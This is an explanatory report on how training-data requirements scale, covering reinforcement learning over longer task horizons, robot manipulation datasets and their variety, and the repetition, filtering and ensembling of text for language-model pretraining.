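In self-play, the system generates its own data by playing, so getting more data takes more computation. In Jones's set-up, each move took a search of 64 positions. At two operations per parameter for each position, producing a sample took about 20 times as much computation as training on it once. Both amounts grow with the size of the network, so the computation spent on generating data doesn't shrink relative to training as models grow, as it would if each sample took a fixed amount to produce. Self-play also depends on an environment that a computer can run exactly and with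 little computation, which is true of Hex but not of most work that people do.

### Longer horizons

In Cotra's formula, the number of single interactions needed to learn a task is proportional to the task's horizon length. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested this with an artificial task. At each step, the system sees a handwritten digit, names it, and immediately receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The digits are random, so a guess does not affect which digits come next.

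To lengthen the horizon, the team changed only how the algorithm shared out credit. With a horizon of 1, each reward counts towards the guess that earned it. With a horizon of 256, it also counts towards hundreds of earlier guesses that had nothing to do with it, though less and less the further back they are. The digits are no harder to recognise, but the training signal is noisier. The predicted noise is roughly:

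Variance of each adjustment ≈ S + P × (h + 1/h − 2)

Here h is the horizon, S is the noise inherent in the task, and P sets the amount of noise from misplaced credit. The bracket is zero at h = 1 and close to h − 2 for long horizons. Averaging over more samples cancels a rise in variance if the number of samples rises by the same factor. The number of samples needed should therefore be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon.

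The measurements mostly agreed. The number of interactions needed for 99% accuracy rose almost in a straight line as the horizon grew from 1 to 256. The fit was worse for larger models and short horizons. At the shortest horizons, the number needed fell as the horizon grew, which Hilton and colleagues suspect was due to imperfect training settings.

The fixed part of the data requirement can keep the total from growing in proportion to the horizon. Suppose a task needs 100 million interactions plus 1 million for each unit of horizon. Lengthening the horizon from 10 to 20 raises the total from 110 million to 120 million, or 9%. Lengthening it from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the total from 1.1 billion to 2.1 billion, or 91%. The total is roughly proportional to the horizon only when the horizon is long enough for the fixed part to be a small share, and the team couldn't say whether realistic tasks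 have horizons that long.

A longer horizon mostly changed the coefficient, so a model of any given size needed more training, but the rate at which data grew with model size changed much less. Hilton and colleagues also measured that rate in three simple video games from a collection called Procgen and in a one-against-one version of the battle game Dota 2. Game scores are awkward for this purpose because reaching 10 points may take considerable skill and reaching 20 only a little more. The team instead rated each system by the least compute with which any model of the same family could match its score.

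They report how the best model size grows with compute, as C^a. The usual conversion, (1−a)/a, gives the data exponents:

| Environment | a | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen, easy and hard versions | 0.40 to 0.65 | 0.54 to 1.5 |
| Dota 2, one against one | About 0.76 | About 0.32 |
| Digit labelling, horizons of 1 to 256 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.52 |

Hilton and colleagues warn against taking the exact values literally. Hoffmann's team had found that language models could need a separate training run for each compute budget, but Hilton's team compared snapshots from long runs instead. Reinforcement learning is also very noisy, and the exponents changed during training. At the longer digit horizons, the larger models had not trained long enough to reach the best trade-off, so the data exponents there are probably too high. The team says careful measurement might show exact proportionality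 in every domain, but calls its own results inconclusive.

The coefficients differed by much more than these flaws could easily explain. Dota 2 and the digit task with a horizon of 1 have similar exponents, but a model of the same size needed about 2,000 times more training on Dota 2. Henighan's team found a factor of only about 20 between small images and text. Longer delays between actions and rewards are a plausible reason, though the games differ from digit labelling in many other ways.

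Each interaction may also require compute to run the environment. If this equals the compute needed to run a model with N_e parameters, total compute is proportional to (N + N_e) × D, where N is the number of parameters in the model being trained and D is the number of interactions. When N_e is much larger than N, doubling the model's size barely changes the compute per interaction but reduces the number of interactions needed. It is therefore usually wasteful to train a model that takes far less compute to run than its environment.

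### When success is rare

The digit task doesn't require exploration, because every guess gets an immediate reward. In many long tasks, a system must find a whole chain of good actions before it gets any reward, and the need for data can then grow exponentially. *h1* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model where a reward arrives only if every step is right, the number of attempts needed for each adjustment grows exponentially with the number of steps. Real tasks may need less or more data than either model suggests. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, points out that the noise also depends on how the actions interact and which attempts the system makes, so there is no universal multiplier based on the length of the task alone.

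Useful attempts are often scarce when language models learn through reinforcement learning. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) compares Sudoku puzzles that take at least 5, 10 or 15 moves, with a reward only for a complete solution. As the puzzles got longer, average rewards fell and differed less from one another, which left the algorithm less to learn from. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), only about 0.2% of attempts were usable for training when the reward depended only on the final outcome. A method that gives more frequent signals raised this to about 95%. Task length therefore matters less if someone can supply a meaningful reward along the way.

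Length is hard to separate from difficulty because long tasks usually also require more knowledge and cleverer reasoning. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained agents, which are language models that act repeatedly in an environment, on tasks with the same rules and kind of reasoning but different numbers of actions. Greater length alone made training severely unstable. The agents had difficulty finding sequences of actions that worked, and the training algorithm could not easily identify which decisions were responsible for the outcome.

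*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that training became stable again when agents were given higher-level actions that bundle several steps together, or when the overall goal was broken into subgoals. Both changes improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. If training collapses because a task is long, more of the same attempts may not fix it, but a shorter route to the same goal can.

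### Learning long tasks from short ones

In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, Villalobos argues that developers can avoid much of the extra data needed for long tasks by doing most of the training on short ones. They can start with a model that has already learned something related (transfer) or use a curriculum, in which the tasks get gradually harder. Language models, for example, first learn to predict the next token, a task with a horizon of one, and only later train on rewards for whole answers.

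The reduction in compute could be large. If 99% of the data points have a horizon of 1 and the other 1% have a horizon of 1,000, the average horizon is about 11. A forecaster who assumed a horizon of 1,000 for all of them would overestimate the compute about 90-fold.

Curricula also make success less rare. If practice on 10-step tasks raises a system's reliability from 90% to 99% per step, it completes 100-step tasks in 37% of attempts instead of one in 38,000, which gives it many more successes to learn from. In the simplified model in *h1*, a curriculum removes the exponential growth and is as good as a reward after every step. But each added step in that model requires something that practice on shorter tasks can't teach, so the curriculum must eventually reach the full length.

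Developers don't necessarily have to collect long tasks to do this. *R-Horizon* (2025) chains existing short problems so that later ones depend on earlier ones, and uses the chains as a low-cost source of training tasks. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent that first learns from pieces of long recorded attempts and then practises with progressively longer time limits. The agent substantially outperformed strong alternatives on very long tasks.

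Some of what a system learns on short tasks carries over to longer ones without further training. Kim and colleagues found that agents trained with reduced horizons did better on longer versions of their tasks. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) aim for the same effect by training systems on nearby goals so that they can reach distant ones.

However, what a model learns on short tasks can quickly stop carrying over as tasks get longer. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned four-step tasks perfectly, then completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. Training directly on the longer tasks worked better, but a budget of 800 example actions covers 200 complete tasks of four steps and only 50 of 16 steps. This model learned from worked examples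 instead of rewards, and the longer tasks also gave it more to keep track of, so length may not be the only reason it failed.

A comparison with people gives some idea of how much transfer from earlier learning reduces the data needed. In the Procgen game StarPilot, a person playing at reduced speed can score about 20 points after a few rounds. Hilton and colleagues extrapolated their results to an infinitely wide network and estimated that it would need 18 million interactions to do the same, about 10,000 times as many as a person. Their networks started from scratch, so they had to learn to recognise objects on a screen before they could learn the game. On Dota 2, where the system receives structured information instead of pictures, the gap was only 100 to 1,000 times, by a crude estimate.

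Villalobos also doubts that anyone can measure horizon length well enough to forecast with it. He estimates that the feedback loop for running a company could be up to 100 million times longer than the one for balancing a pole on a hand. But a new manager also learns from events within a day or a week, and nobody knows how to divide the job into pieces with shorter feedback loops or how much each piece matters. The alternative is to fit a scaling law to the job itself, which requires experiments that few organisations can run and covers only existing training methods. He would keep a broad range of horizons, as Cotra did, and give more weight to the shorter ones.

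The same difficulty arises with software agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 22-minute run of 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the agent: renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Repeated failures can also stretch a 20-step task to 80 steps, so the length of a run partly reflects how badly it went. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, notes that researchers often confuse the number of steps in a task with the amount of text a model can handle at once or its ability to retain information between sessions. A model could get much better at reading long documents without getting better at long tasks.

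### When more data doesn't help

A curriculum requires the system to practise, but in offline reinforcement learning it has only a fixed record of past behaviour. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested how well a system could learn from a very large record. They generated up to a billion data points for each of four simulated robot tasks, about 1,000 times more than usual. Each data point was a single step. One task was to rearrange eight cubes, two were button puzzles for a robot arm, and one was to walk a humanoid robot through a giant maze. The team removed other obstacles as far as possible, for example by giving the system exact positions instead of camera images.

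None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks. All four failed completely on the cubes, and on the other tasks performance often levelled off far below 100%. Using networks up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, improved performance on some tasks but sometimes reduced it. The data probably did not cause these failures, because the same methods could solve versions with fewer objects when trained on recordings made by the same scripts. Where performance levels off below the target, no amount of data is enough, so there is no data exponent to measure.

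Park and colleagues give two reasons why a long horizon makes learning difficult. First, the right action towards a distant goal can depend on the layout of the entire maze or puzzle, which makes it hard to learn. Second, many of these methods estimate the value of a situation, meaning the reward expected to follow from it, using their own estimate for the next situation, which depends on the one after that, and so on. Errors near the end of the task therefore spread back to the beginning and build up along the way.

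The team showed how errors build up using a simulated combination lock of 256 to 4,096 steps, where a wrong choice sends the player back to the start. They compared a standard algorithm, which looks one step ahead, with a version that looks 64 steps ahead. On the longest lock, looking further ahead cuts the chain of estimates from 4,096 links to 64. The standard algorithm's errors were much larger, and its performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Making its network bigger or its learning rate smaller helped little or not at all.

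Shortening the horizon also helped on the robot tasks, without larger networks. Some methods looked several steps ahead when they estimated value. Others had one part of the system choose a subgoal and another choose actions to reach it. Only methods that did both made real progress on all four tasks, and even these didn't master them all with a billion data points. Park and colleagues note that next-token prediction doesn't have the same build-up of errors. So their result is strong evidence about offline methods that chain value estimates together, but weaker evidence about language models.

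### How much an attempt can teach

When the only reward is for success or failure at the end, an attempt provides at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Ord compares this with next-token prediction in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), written for the university's AI Governance Initiative:

| Kind of training | Tokens before the model gets a signal | Information per token |
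|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | 1 | About 3 bits for most of training |
| Reasoning problems | More than 10,000 | Less than 0.0001 bits |
| Tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours | About 1 million | Less than 0.000001 bits |

The million tokens in the last row are Ord's guess, because companies rarely publish such figures. An attempt yields at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate, an attempt yields 0.47 bits on average, and at 1% only 0.08. An attempt ten times longer takes ten times as many tokens but still yields at most one bit, so this argument implies the same proportion between horizon and compute as Cotra's. It doesn't predict how the need for data grows with model size.

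Ord notes that his figures are limits on what a model could learn, and that training may fall short of them in either case. Partial credit for unfinished work would raise the limit. He also points out that knowing whether a task succeeded is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. He expects the shortage of information to limit breadth more than depth, so that models become very good at the tasks they practise but improve less at everything else.

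The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers a stronger reply, which is that the reward provides few bits of information, but those bits concern the outcome itself. Reinforcement learning can take a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within a few hundred or thousand training steps, and it sometimes produces clear gains in ten. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts provides a signal at every token but works less well in practice, so information per token is not decisive. The essay's explanation is that most tokens in an attempt have little effect on the outcome, so learning to predict them mostly adds noise.

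The explanation is speculative, as the essay acknowledges, and it implies that Ord is partly right. Reinforcement learning works on language models because earlier training has already taught them most of what they need. It couldn't teach a language from scratch, and it stalls when the model almost never succeeds. Developers therefore add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns from text that resembles the target task until it succeeds often enough for rewards to be useful. If this account is right, the number of long attempts a model needs depends mainly on how much it still has to learn. Some of the demand for data then shifts to mid-training, for which someone must find or produce good examples of long tasks.

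There are still few public measurements of how reinforcement learning scales. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more compute when it answers. He relies mainly on OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times more training compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more compute for answering raised it from about 20% to 80%.

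Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and the slopes are estimated from a handful of points. In separate experiments at much smaller scale, a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope. If the same were possible for o1, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to about 100-fold. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that much of the gain comes from models learning to use longer answers. Some of the extra compute therefore goes to longer attempts instead of more attempts, so the number of attempts grows more slowly than the compute in these charts.

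## Data and the variety of situations in robot manipulation

A robot that folds towels reliably on one laboratory table may fail in a kitchen with different lighting and a thicker towel. Preventing this requires data on many objects, places and skills, and developers started with very little. Language models could learn from text people had already written, but nobody had been recording the movements of robot arms. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites an estimate by the roboticist Ken Goldberg that the largest collections of remote-controlled robot data amount to about a year of experience. A person would need some 100,000 years to read and view the text and pictures used to train a model that handles both.

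### New places and new objects

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how variety in the training data affects how well a robot learns a single task. People demonstrated the task with a handheld gripper, and a robot arm learned to imitate them. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, the team recorded about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in every place. They trained systems on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these place-object pairs, then tested them in eight new places with new objects. Testers scored each attempt, and a perfect score was 1.

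The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of pairs. For the mouse task, the score with 32 pairs was about 0.93, and the team forecast that reaching 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. Cutting the shortfall from 0.07 to 0.01 would therefore take about 37 times as many pairs, which implies an exponent of about 0.5. At that rate, halving the shortfall would take nearly four times as many pairs. The fit has only six points, and the team did not test the forecast.

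Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 16 places and four objects in each, the team had more than 6,400 demonstrations, but performance levelled off at about 800. With one object per place, the number of useful demonstrations grew in proportion to the number of place-object pairs in the training set. Performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, or about 50 per pair.

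However, the robot doesn't need training in every place where it will work. After training on 32 pairs, with 50 demonstrations of each, it succeeded in new places between 85% and 92.5% of the time on four tasks, including folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for the towel and charger tasks in one afternoon. The robot adapted to new objects more easily than to new places. When the team kept the place fixed, eight training objects were enough for a score above 0.8 on objects the robot had never handled.

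These small numbers depend on a much larger amount of earlier training data. The part of the network that interprets camera images had already learned from other pictures, and when the team trained it from scratch instead, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Each system also learned only one task. Lin and colleagues expect that a robot able to take on new tasks would need data from thousands of tasks.

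### Why hours are a poor measure of robot data

If the rule of 50 holds more widely, 3,200 demonstrations from two places are worth little more than 100, while 3,200 from 64 places are all useful. On a chart of performance against volume, the two datasets would count as equal. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) describes a similar plateau for another robot and task. Going from 400 to 800 demonstrations raised success from 37.5% to 65%, but going from 3,200 to 6,400 brought no further gain.

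*Physical AI* attributes the problem to the nested structure of datasets. Video frames are grouped within demonstrations, demonstrations within rooms, and rooms within sites, and neighbouring items resemble one another. Counting frames or hours treats these similar items as independent. The monograph recommends instead counting separate interactions and measuring their spread over tasks, scenes, objects and robots.

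Some kinds of variety also help more than others. One study cited in the monograph found that variety in camera positions and object arrangement mattered most. In Lin's experiments, recording several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but made almost no difference once there were 16.

The figure of 50 also depends on the task. Pouring and placing don't require much precision, and in simulations by Xu and colleagues, the number of demonstrations needed rose steeply as the allowed error shrank.

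### From remote-controlled robots to cameras on people

Researchers traditionally collect demonstrations by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely, often by moving a matching pair of arms. The recording contains the data the robot needs for learning: what its cameras saw, what commands it received and how its joints moved. But every hour of data occupies a robot and an operator, and someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. For DROID, a well-known public dataset, 50 people at 13 institutions took a year to collect 76,000 demonstrations, or about 350 hours.

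Other methods take the robot out of the process. A handheld gripper records how a robot's fingers should move, an exoskeleton worn on the arms records the joints as well, and a head-mounted camera films people using their own hands. *Physical AI* compares them using figures from separate studies:

| Method | Equipment price | Reported speed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | About $20,000 for a two-armed system, robots included | 135 demonstrations an hour | Occupies a robot |
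| Exoskeleton | About $600 for two arms | 5.7 seconds per task, compared with 17.3 by teleoperation | The operator feels little of the force |
| Handheld gripper | A few hundred dollars | About 117 demonstrations per person-hour | No record of the robot's joints |
| Head-mounted camera | The price of a camera or smart glasses | 1,400 demonstrations an hour | No robot commands or forces |

The studies used different tasks, so speeds can be compared only where one study measured two methods. The figures of 135 and 1,400 can be compared because both come from EgoMimic.

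The monograph gives no full cost per hour, which would include wages, supervision and processing. If an operator earns $20 an hour and the $20,000 system lasts for 2,000 hours of recording, teleoperation costs roughly $30 an hour, a third of it for equipment. At EgoMimic's speeds, that is about 22 cents per demonstration, compared with 1.4 cents in wages for human video. Most of this sixteenfold difference arises because people work faster with their own hands than by teleoperation, rather than from the price of the robot.

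Human demonstrations are quicker to record than robot demonstrations, but each one may teach the robot less, because human hands differ from grippers and software must estimate the movements from video. In EgoMimic, an extra hour of human data improved the robot more than an extra hour of robot data, but the human hour contained ten times as many demonstrations. The human hour could therefore have helped more even if each demonstration in it taught the robot considerably less.

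### Half a million hours

The largest collection of this kind that a company has described belongs to Generalist, a robotics start-up. When it announced a model in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* in November 2025, the company had 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, it records the equivalent of all of DROID about every six hours.

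Generalist used the recordings for pretraining, the broad first stage of learning, and then fine-tuned the model, meaning that it continued training on a smaller set of examples of particular tasks. It reported this law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the error in predicting the next action on a set of tasks after fine-tuning, and D is the number of recorded movement sequences in the pretraining data. D_c and α are constants fitted to that set of tasks. This is a power law in which L approaches zero as D grows. It can't hold indefinitely, because there are often several good ways to pick up a shirt, and no model can always predict which one a particular person chose.

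Extra data helped only the larger models. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in training, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. A company that collects more data may therefore need a larger model to benefit from it, but this comparison covers too few sizes to give a reliable estimate of how model size should grow with data. *Physical AI* reports an estimate for driving. In a study of 500,000 hours of driving, the best model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the dataset, which means the dataset grew as model size to the power of about 0.67.

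In April 2026, Generalist introduced GEN-1, which it had pretrained on half a million hours of data from wearable devices, with no robot data at all. Each new task then took about one hour of robot data, during which the model had to learn both the task and the robot's body. The company published these success rates:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
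| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The company is reporting on its own product and chose the tasks. It acknowledges that other tasks fell short of 99%. The comparison between GEN-0 and GEN-1 also can't isolate the effect of data, because GEN-1 had more computation, better algorithms and practice through reinforcement learning. The gap between GEN-0 and a model with no pretraining is better evidence that experience of other activities helps a robot learn a new one.

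### A fixed gain for each doubling

Research groups have since published experiments in which they varied the hours of data. Most describe their results with a log-linear law instead of a power law:

Score = a + b × log₂(D)

Each doubling of D adds the same amount, b, to the score. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours brings the same gain as going from 10,000 to 20,000, although the second step takes ten times as many extra hours. To improve at a steady pace, a developer must double its data at regular intervals. Generalist's stock of data would double in about a year at 10,000 hours a week, but the next doubling would take two years unless collection sped up.

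In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video from cameras worn on people's heads. They then fine-tuned each model on at most 100 robot demonstrations per task. The five tasks included rolling up a shirt and transferring liquid with a syringe. The average task-completion score, which gives credit for partial progress, rose from 0.30 to 0.71, or about 0.09 per doubling of video hours.

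The error in predicting human movements followed a nearly perfect straight line against the logarithm of the amount of data. The team gives the formula as L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D), with D in hours, but this would make the squared error negative beyond about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, so that the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range tested.

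Even then, the line reaches zero error at about 3 million hours, so the error must stop following it before then. A power law through the same two end points stays within 3% of the line across the tested range, but predicts 2.5 times as much error at 1 million hours. A twentyfold range of data is too narrow to show which one to use for a forecast, even if the fit is close.

*UniWAM* (2026) reports similar growth for robot data. When the data increased from 250 to 5,000 hours, success on a simulated test with unfamiliar backgrounds and clutter rose from 35% to 67%, or about 7 percentage points per doubling. Roughly a third of the hours in the full robot dataset came from a simulator. Adding an equal amount of human video worsened the results when there was little data but improved them from about 1,000 hours onwards. The paper suggests that a model can't learn to overcome the visual and physical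 differences between people and robots from a small dataset. Its fitted line for the error reaches zero at about 41,000 hours of combined data, only four times the largest amount tested.

The widest test of variety comes from *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), by the robot maker AgiBot. The team tried its models on 100 tasks in 20 groups of skills, such as pouring, stacking and wiping, with unfamiliar scenes and objects and no fine-tuning for any task. Each success rate is an average over 1,000 attempts. A log-linear law would give the same gain per tenfold increase in every row:

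| Training data | Success, main robot | Gain per tenfold increase | Success, second robot | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 to 1,200 hours | 17.1% to 22.6% | 9 points | 13.4% to 21.0% | 13 points |
| 1,200 to 5,000 hours | 22.6% to 27.3% | 8 points | 21.0% to 23.5% | 4 points |
| 5,000 to 30,000 hours | 27.3% to 44.1% | 22 points | 23.5% to 31.1% | 10 points |
| Whole range | 17.1% to 44.1% | 13.5 points | 13.4% to 31.1% | 9 points |

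For the main robot, performance improved more than twice as much per tenfold increase in data over the last step as over either earlier step. This could suggest accelerating returns, but the runs didn't use equal amounts of computation. Each model trained until it had gone through its data once or reached a time limit, so models with more data could also train for longer.

The figure of 300 hours is also misleading because every model started from the same two components, which the team had already trained on 39,000 hours of video and 32,000 hours of robot movements. The experiment measures the value of extra data in the final stage of training, and a robot trained on only 300 hours in total would probably do much worse.

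Any projection depends heavily on the rate used. At the average of 13.5 points, going from 44% to 90% success would take about 2,500 times more data, or 75 million hours. At the rate of the last step, it would take about 130 times more, or 4 million hours, which is eight times what Generalist has.

Unlike AgiBot's experiment, *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) controlled for the length of training. Every model got the same number of training steps and the same robot data, and only the amount of human video varied, from none to 7,831 hours. Success on four real tasks rose with each increase in video, so longer training can't explain the whole benefit of more data.

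Two other experiments support the same conclusion, but they measured prediction error rather than success. The error fell log-linearly as the training data increased from 250 to 10,000 hours in *IronMind* (2026) and from 2,000 to 20,000 hours in *Motus2* (2026). *Motus2* counted its hours before removing poor recordings, so its models learned from less data than stated.

A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will perform better. Zheng and colleagues found that lower error went with better performance across their five dataset sizes, but Lin and colleagues found that prediction error often failed to match performance in the real world, so they relied on more than 15,000 real attempts instead.

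### The cost of one more skill

Averages over 100 tasks hide large differences between skills. AgiBot's team compared the hours of training data for each group of skills with its largest model's success on the main robot, leaving out closing things because it was too easy. Among the other 19 groups, those with more data did much better, with a correlation of 0.80. Each tenfold increase in a skill's hours of data went with about seven times higher odds of success. By that trend, a skill with 10% success would reach about 44% with ten times more data.

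Wiping and sweeping are similar movements, but wiping had 824 hours of training data and succeeded 77% of the time, while sweeping had 65 hours and succeeded 3% of the time. Zipping had only 16 hours and never succeeded in 240 attempts on either robot at any scale.

Hours of data can't be the whole explanation, though. If sweeping had as much data as wiping, the trend would predict about 23% success, far below 77%. Some skills are harder, and developers may collect less data on them for that reason. The comparison is also between different skills, and nobody added data to one skill while holding the rest fixed.

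The uneven coverage still affects how much data is needed to add variety. If AgiBot enlarged its whole dataset in the same proportions until zipping had as many hours as wiping, it would need 50 times more data, or 1.5 million hours. Collecting only the missing zipping data would take about 800 hours. When the main shortage is in data on rare skills, a forecast based on total volume can greatly overstate how much data a targeted effort would need.

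Robots can also learn skills from data recorded on other robots. The second robot supplied less than 2% of the recordings in the final stage, but its success rate more than doubled as the overall dataset grew. It succeeded at flipping objects 20% of the time with only 1.2 hours of its own data.

Fine-tuning a pretrained model can make it highly reliable on a chosen task with less data. According to *Physical AI*, a Toyota Research Institute study found that a pretrained model needed a fifth to a third as much data for a new task as a model trained on that task alone. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model's results were mixed.

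Under this approach, pretraining takes a large, fixed amount of data, and each new task adds a small amount. If every new task took one hour of robot data, as Generalist reports for its examples, 1,000 tasks would add only 0.2% to half a million hours of pretraining data. Total data would then grow far more slowly than the number of tasks, until the robot met tasks unlike anything in its pretraining.

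How soon that happens depends on how much new tasks have in common with old ones. Zheng and colleagues added a middle stage of training on 344 tabletop tasks, with 50 hours of human data and only 4 hours of robot data. Their robot then learned to fold a shirt with 88% success from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It reached 55% on unscrewing water bottles, with the same number of demonstrations for each bottle. The middle stage included neither task, but it did include similar movements, and the team credits this overlap for the result. Models trained without the human video failed, as did models trained without the middle stage.

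## Data quality, repetition and synthetic data

The power laws in the earlier sections count every data point equally. But a developer who runs short of text can train on it repeatedly, remove the lowest-quality part, or have a language model rewrite it, and each of these changes how much a model learns from each token. A training run of a trillion tokens might use a trillion different tokens, or make 40 passes over 25 billion tokens.

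Repeated, filtered and synthetic datasets can be compared by their effective data, the amount of fresh data that would help as much. To measure it, researchers train models on various amounts of fresh text, one pass each, and plot the loss. They then train a model on the dataset in question and use the curve to find how much fresh text would have given the same loss. The result applies to a particular model size and test, so the same dataset can match more fresh text for a small model than for a large one.

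If a method multiplies the value of a stock of data by the same factor at every model size, it lowers the coefficient but doesn't change the data exponent. If the factor shrinks as models grow, the need for fresh data grows faster than the need for effective data.

### Repeating the same text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some of them on a single pass and others on many. They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced the token count with effective data:

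D_eff = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant, which they estimated at about 15. Each pass is worth slightly less than the one before:

| Passes | Effective data, as a multiple of the stock | Value of the last pass, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 38% |
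| 40 | 14.9 | 8% |
| Unlimited | 16 | 0% |

The usual summary is that four passes over the same data are nearly as good as fresh data, that gains are small after about 16 passes, and that they end by about 40. In one experiment supporting the claim about four passes, a model with 8.7 billion parameters finished with a loss only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. However, loss changes slowly with data, so a small difference in loss can mean a larger difference in effective data. By the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla formula, a 0.5% higher loss corresponds to about 16% less fresh text, so the four passes would be worth one pass over about 3.4 times as much fresh text.

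If effective data must grow in proportion to model size, 16 passes over the same text can support a model about ten times larger than one pass can, using about 170 times the compute. Beyond that, the developer needs new text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and web text grows 3%. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the compute requires twice the data, so 16 passes would cover about three and a half years of growth in compute.

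Other kinds of text can add to the stock of training data. In Muennighoff's experiments, replacing up to half of the English text with Python code did not hurt performance on English tasks. Doubling the stock with code and then training on all of it four times would give eight times as many training tokens, which the team expected to be about as good as having eight times as much unique data.

### Overfitting and its remedies

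In Muennighoff's formula, an extra pass over the data may add nothing, but it never makes the model worse. Real models can get worse because they overfit. This happened in the team's own runs, and the formula greatly underestimated the loss of models trained for 44 passes. The team expected that regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting) could prevent this.

Kim and colleagues tested this with just 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With standard settings, a model with 300 million parameters got worse after too many passes over the data. Larger models didn't solve the problem. One with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the team chose the best number of passes for each. The lowest loss they reached was about 3.75.

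Their main remedy was stronger weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every adjustment, so a parameter stays large only if fitting the training text keeps enlarging it. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. The loss then fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. The team also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. Three models of 300 million parameters each, combined this way, had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size was 3.17.

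Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added another remedy on top of strong weight decay. Their models trained on each passage twice, once as written and once with random tokens hidden. Hiding tokens makes it harder to recognise a passage by its incidental details, so the model must rely more on patterns that also hold elsewhere. The extra training takes more compute, but the finished model runs as before. The table gives each gain as the factor by which a developer without the remedy would have to enlarge the stock of unique text:

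| Remedy | Compared with | With models actually trained | Extrapolated to unlimited size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | Standard settings, with the best number of passes | 2.09 | 2.29 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | Standard settings, with the best number of passes | 3.75 | 5.17 |
| Hidden tokens | Strong weight decay | Not reported | About 1.3 |

The gains Kim and colleagues report add to those from repetition, since their baseline already makes several passes over the data. They also don't require a huge final model. The team had an ensemble of eight models write text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original data. That model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of its size.

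A test on mathematics text produced a larger figure, but the comparison overstates the method's benefit. An ensemble of eight models, each trained for several passes over 4 billion tokens, scored 40.6% on three benchmarks, while one model trained in the standard way on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. Much of the ensemble's improvement came from smaller batches, which raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5% without repetition or ensembling. The model trained on 73 billion tokens didn't use smaller batches.

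A forecast depends on whether these factors hold for larger stocks of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues repeated the work with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The loss fell with the size of the stock at nearly the same rate for every method, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. If that continues, the methods change only the coefficient, and developers using them would need about a fifth as much text at every scale. But this conclusion is extrapolated from four small datasets, whose limits are themselves extrapolations.

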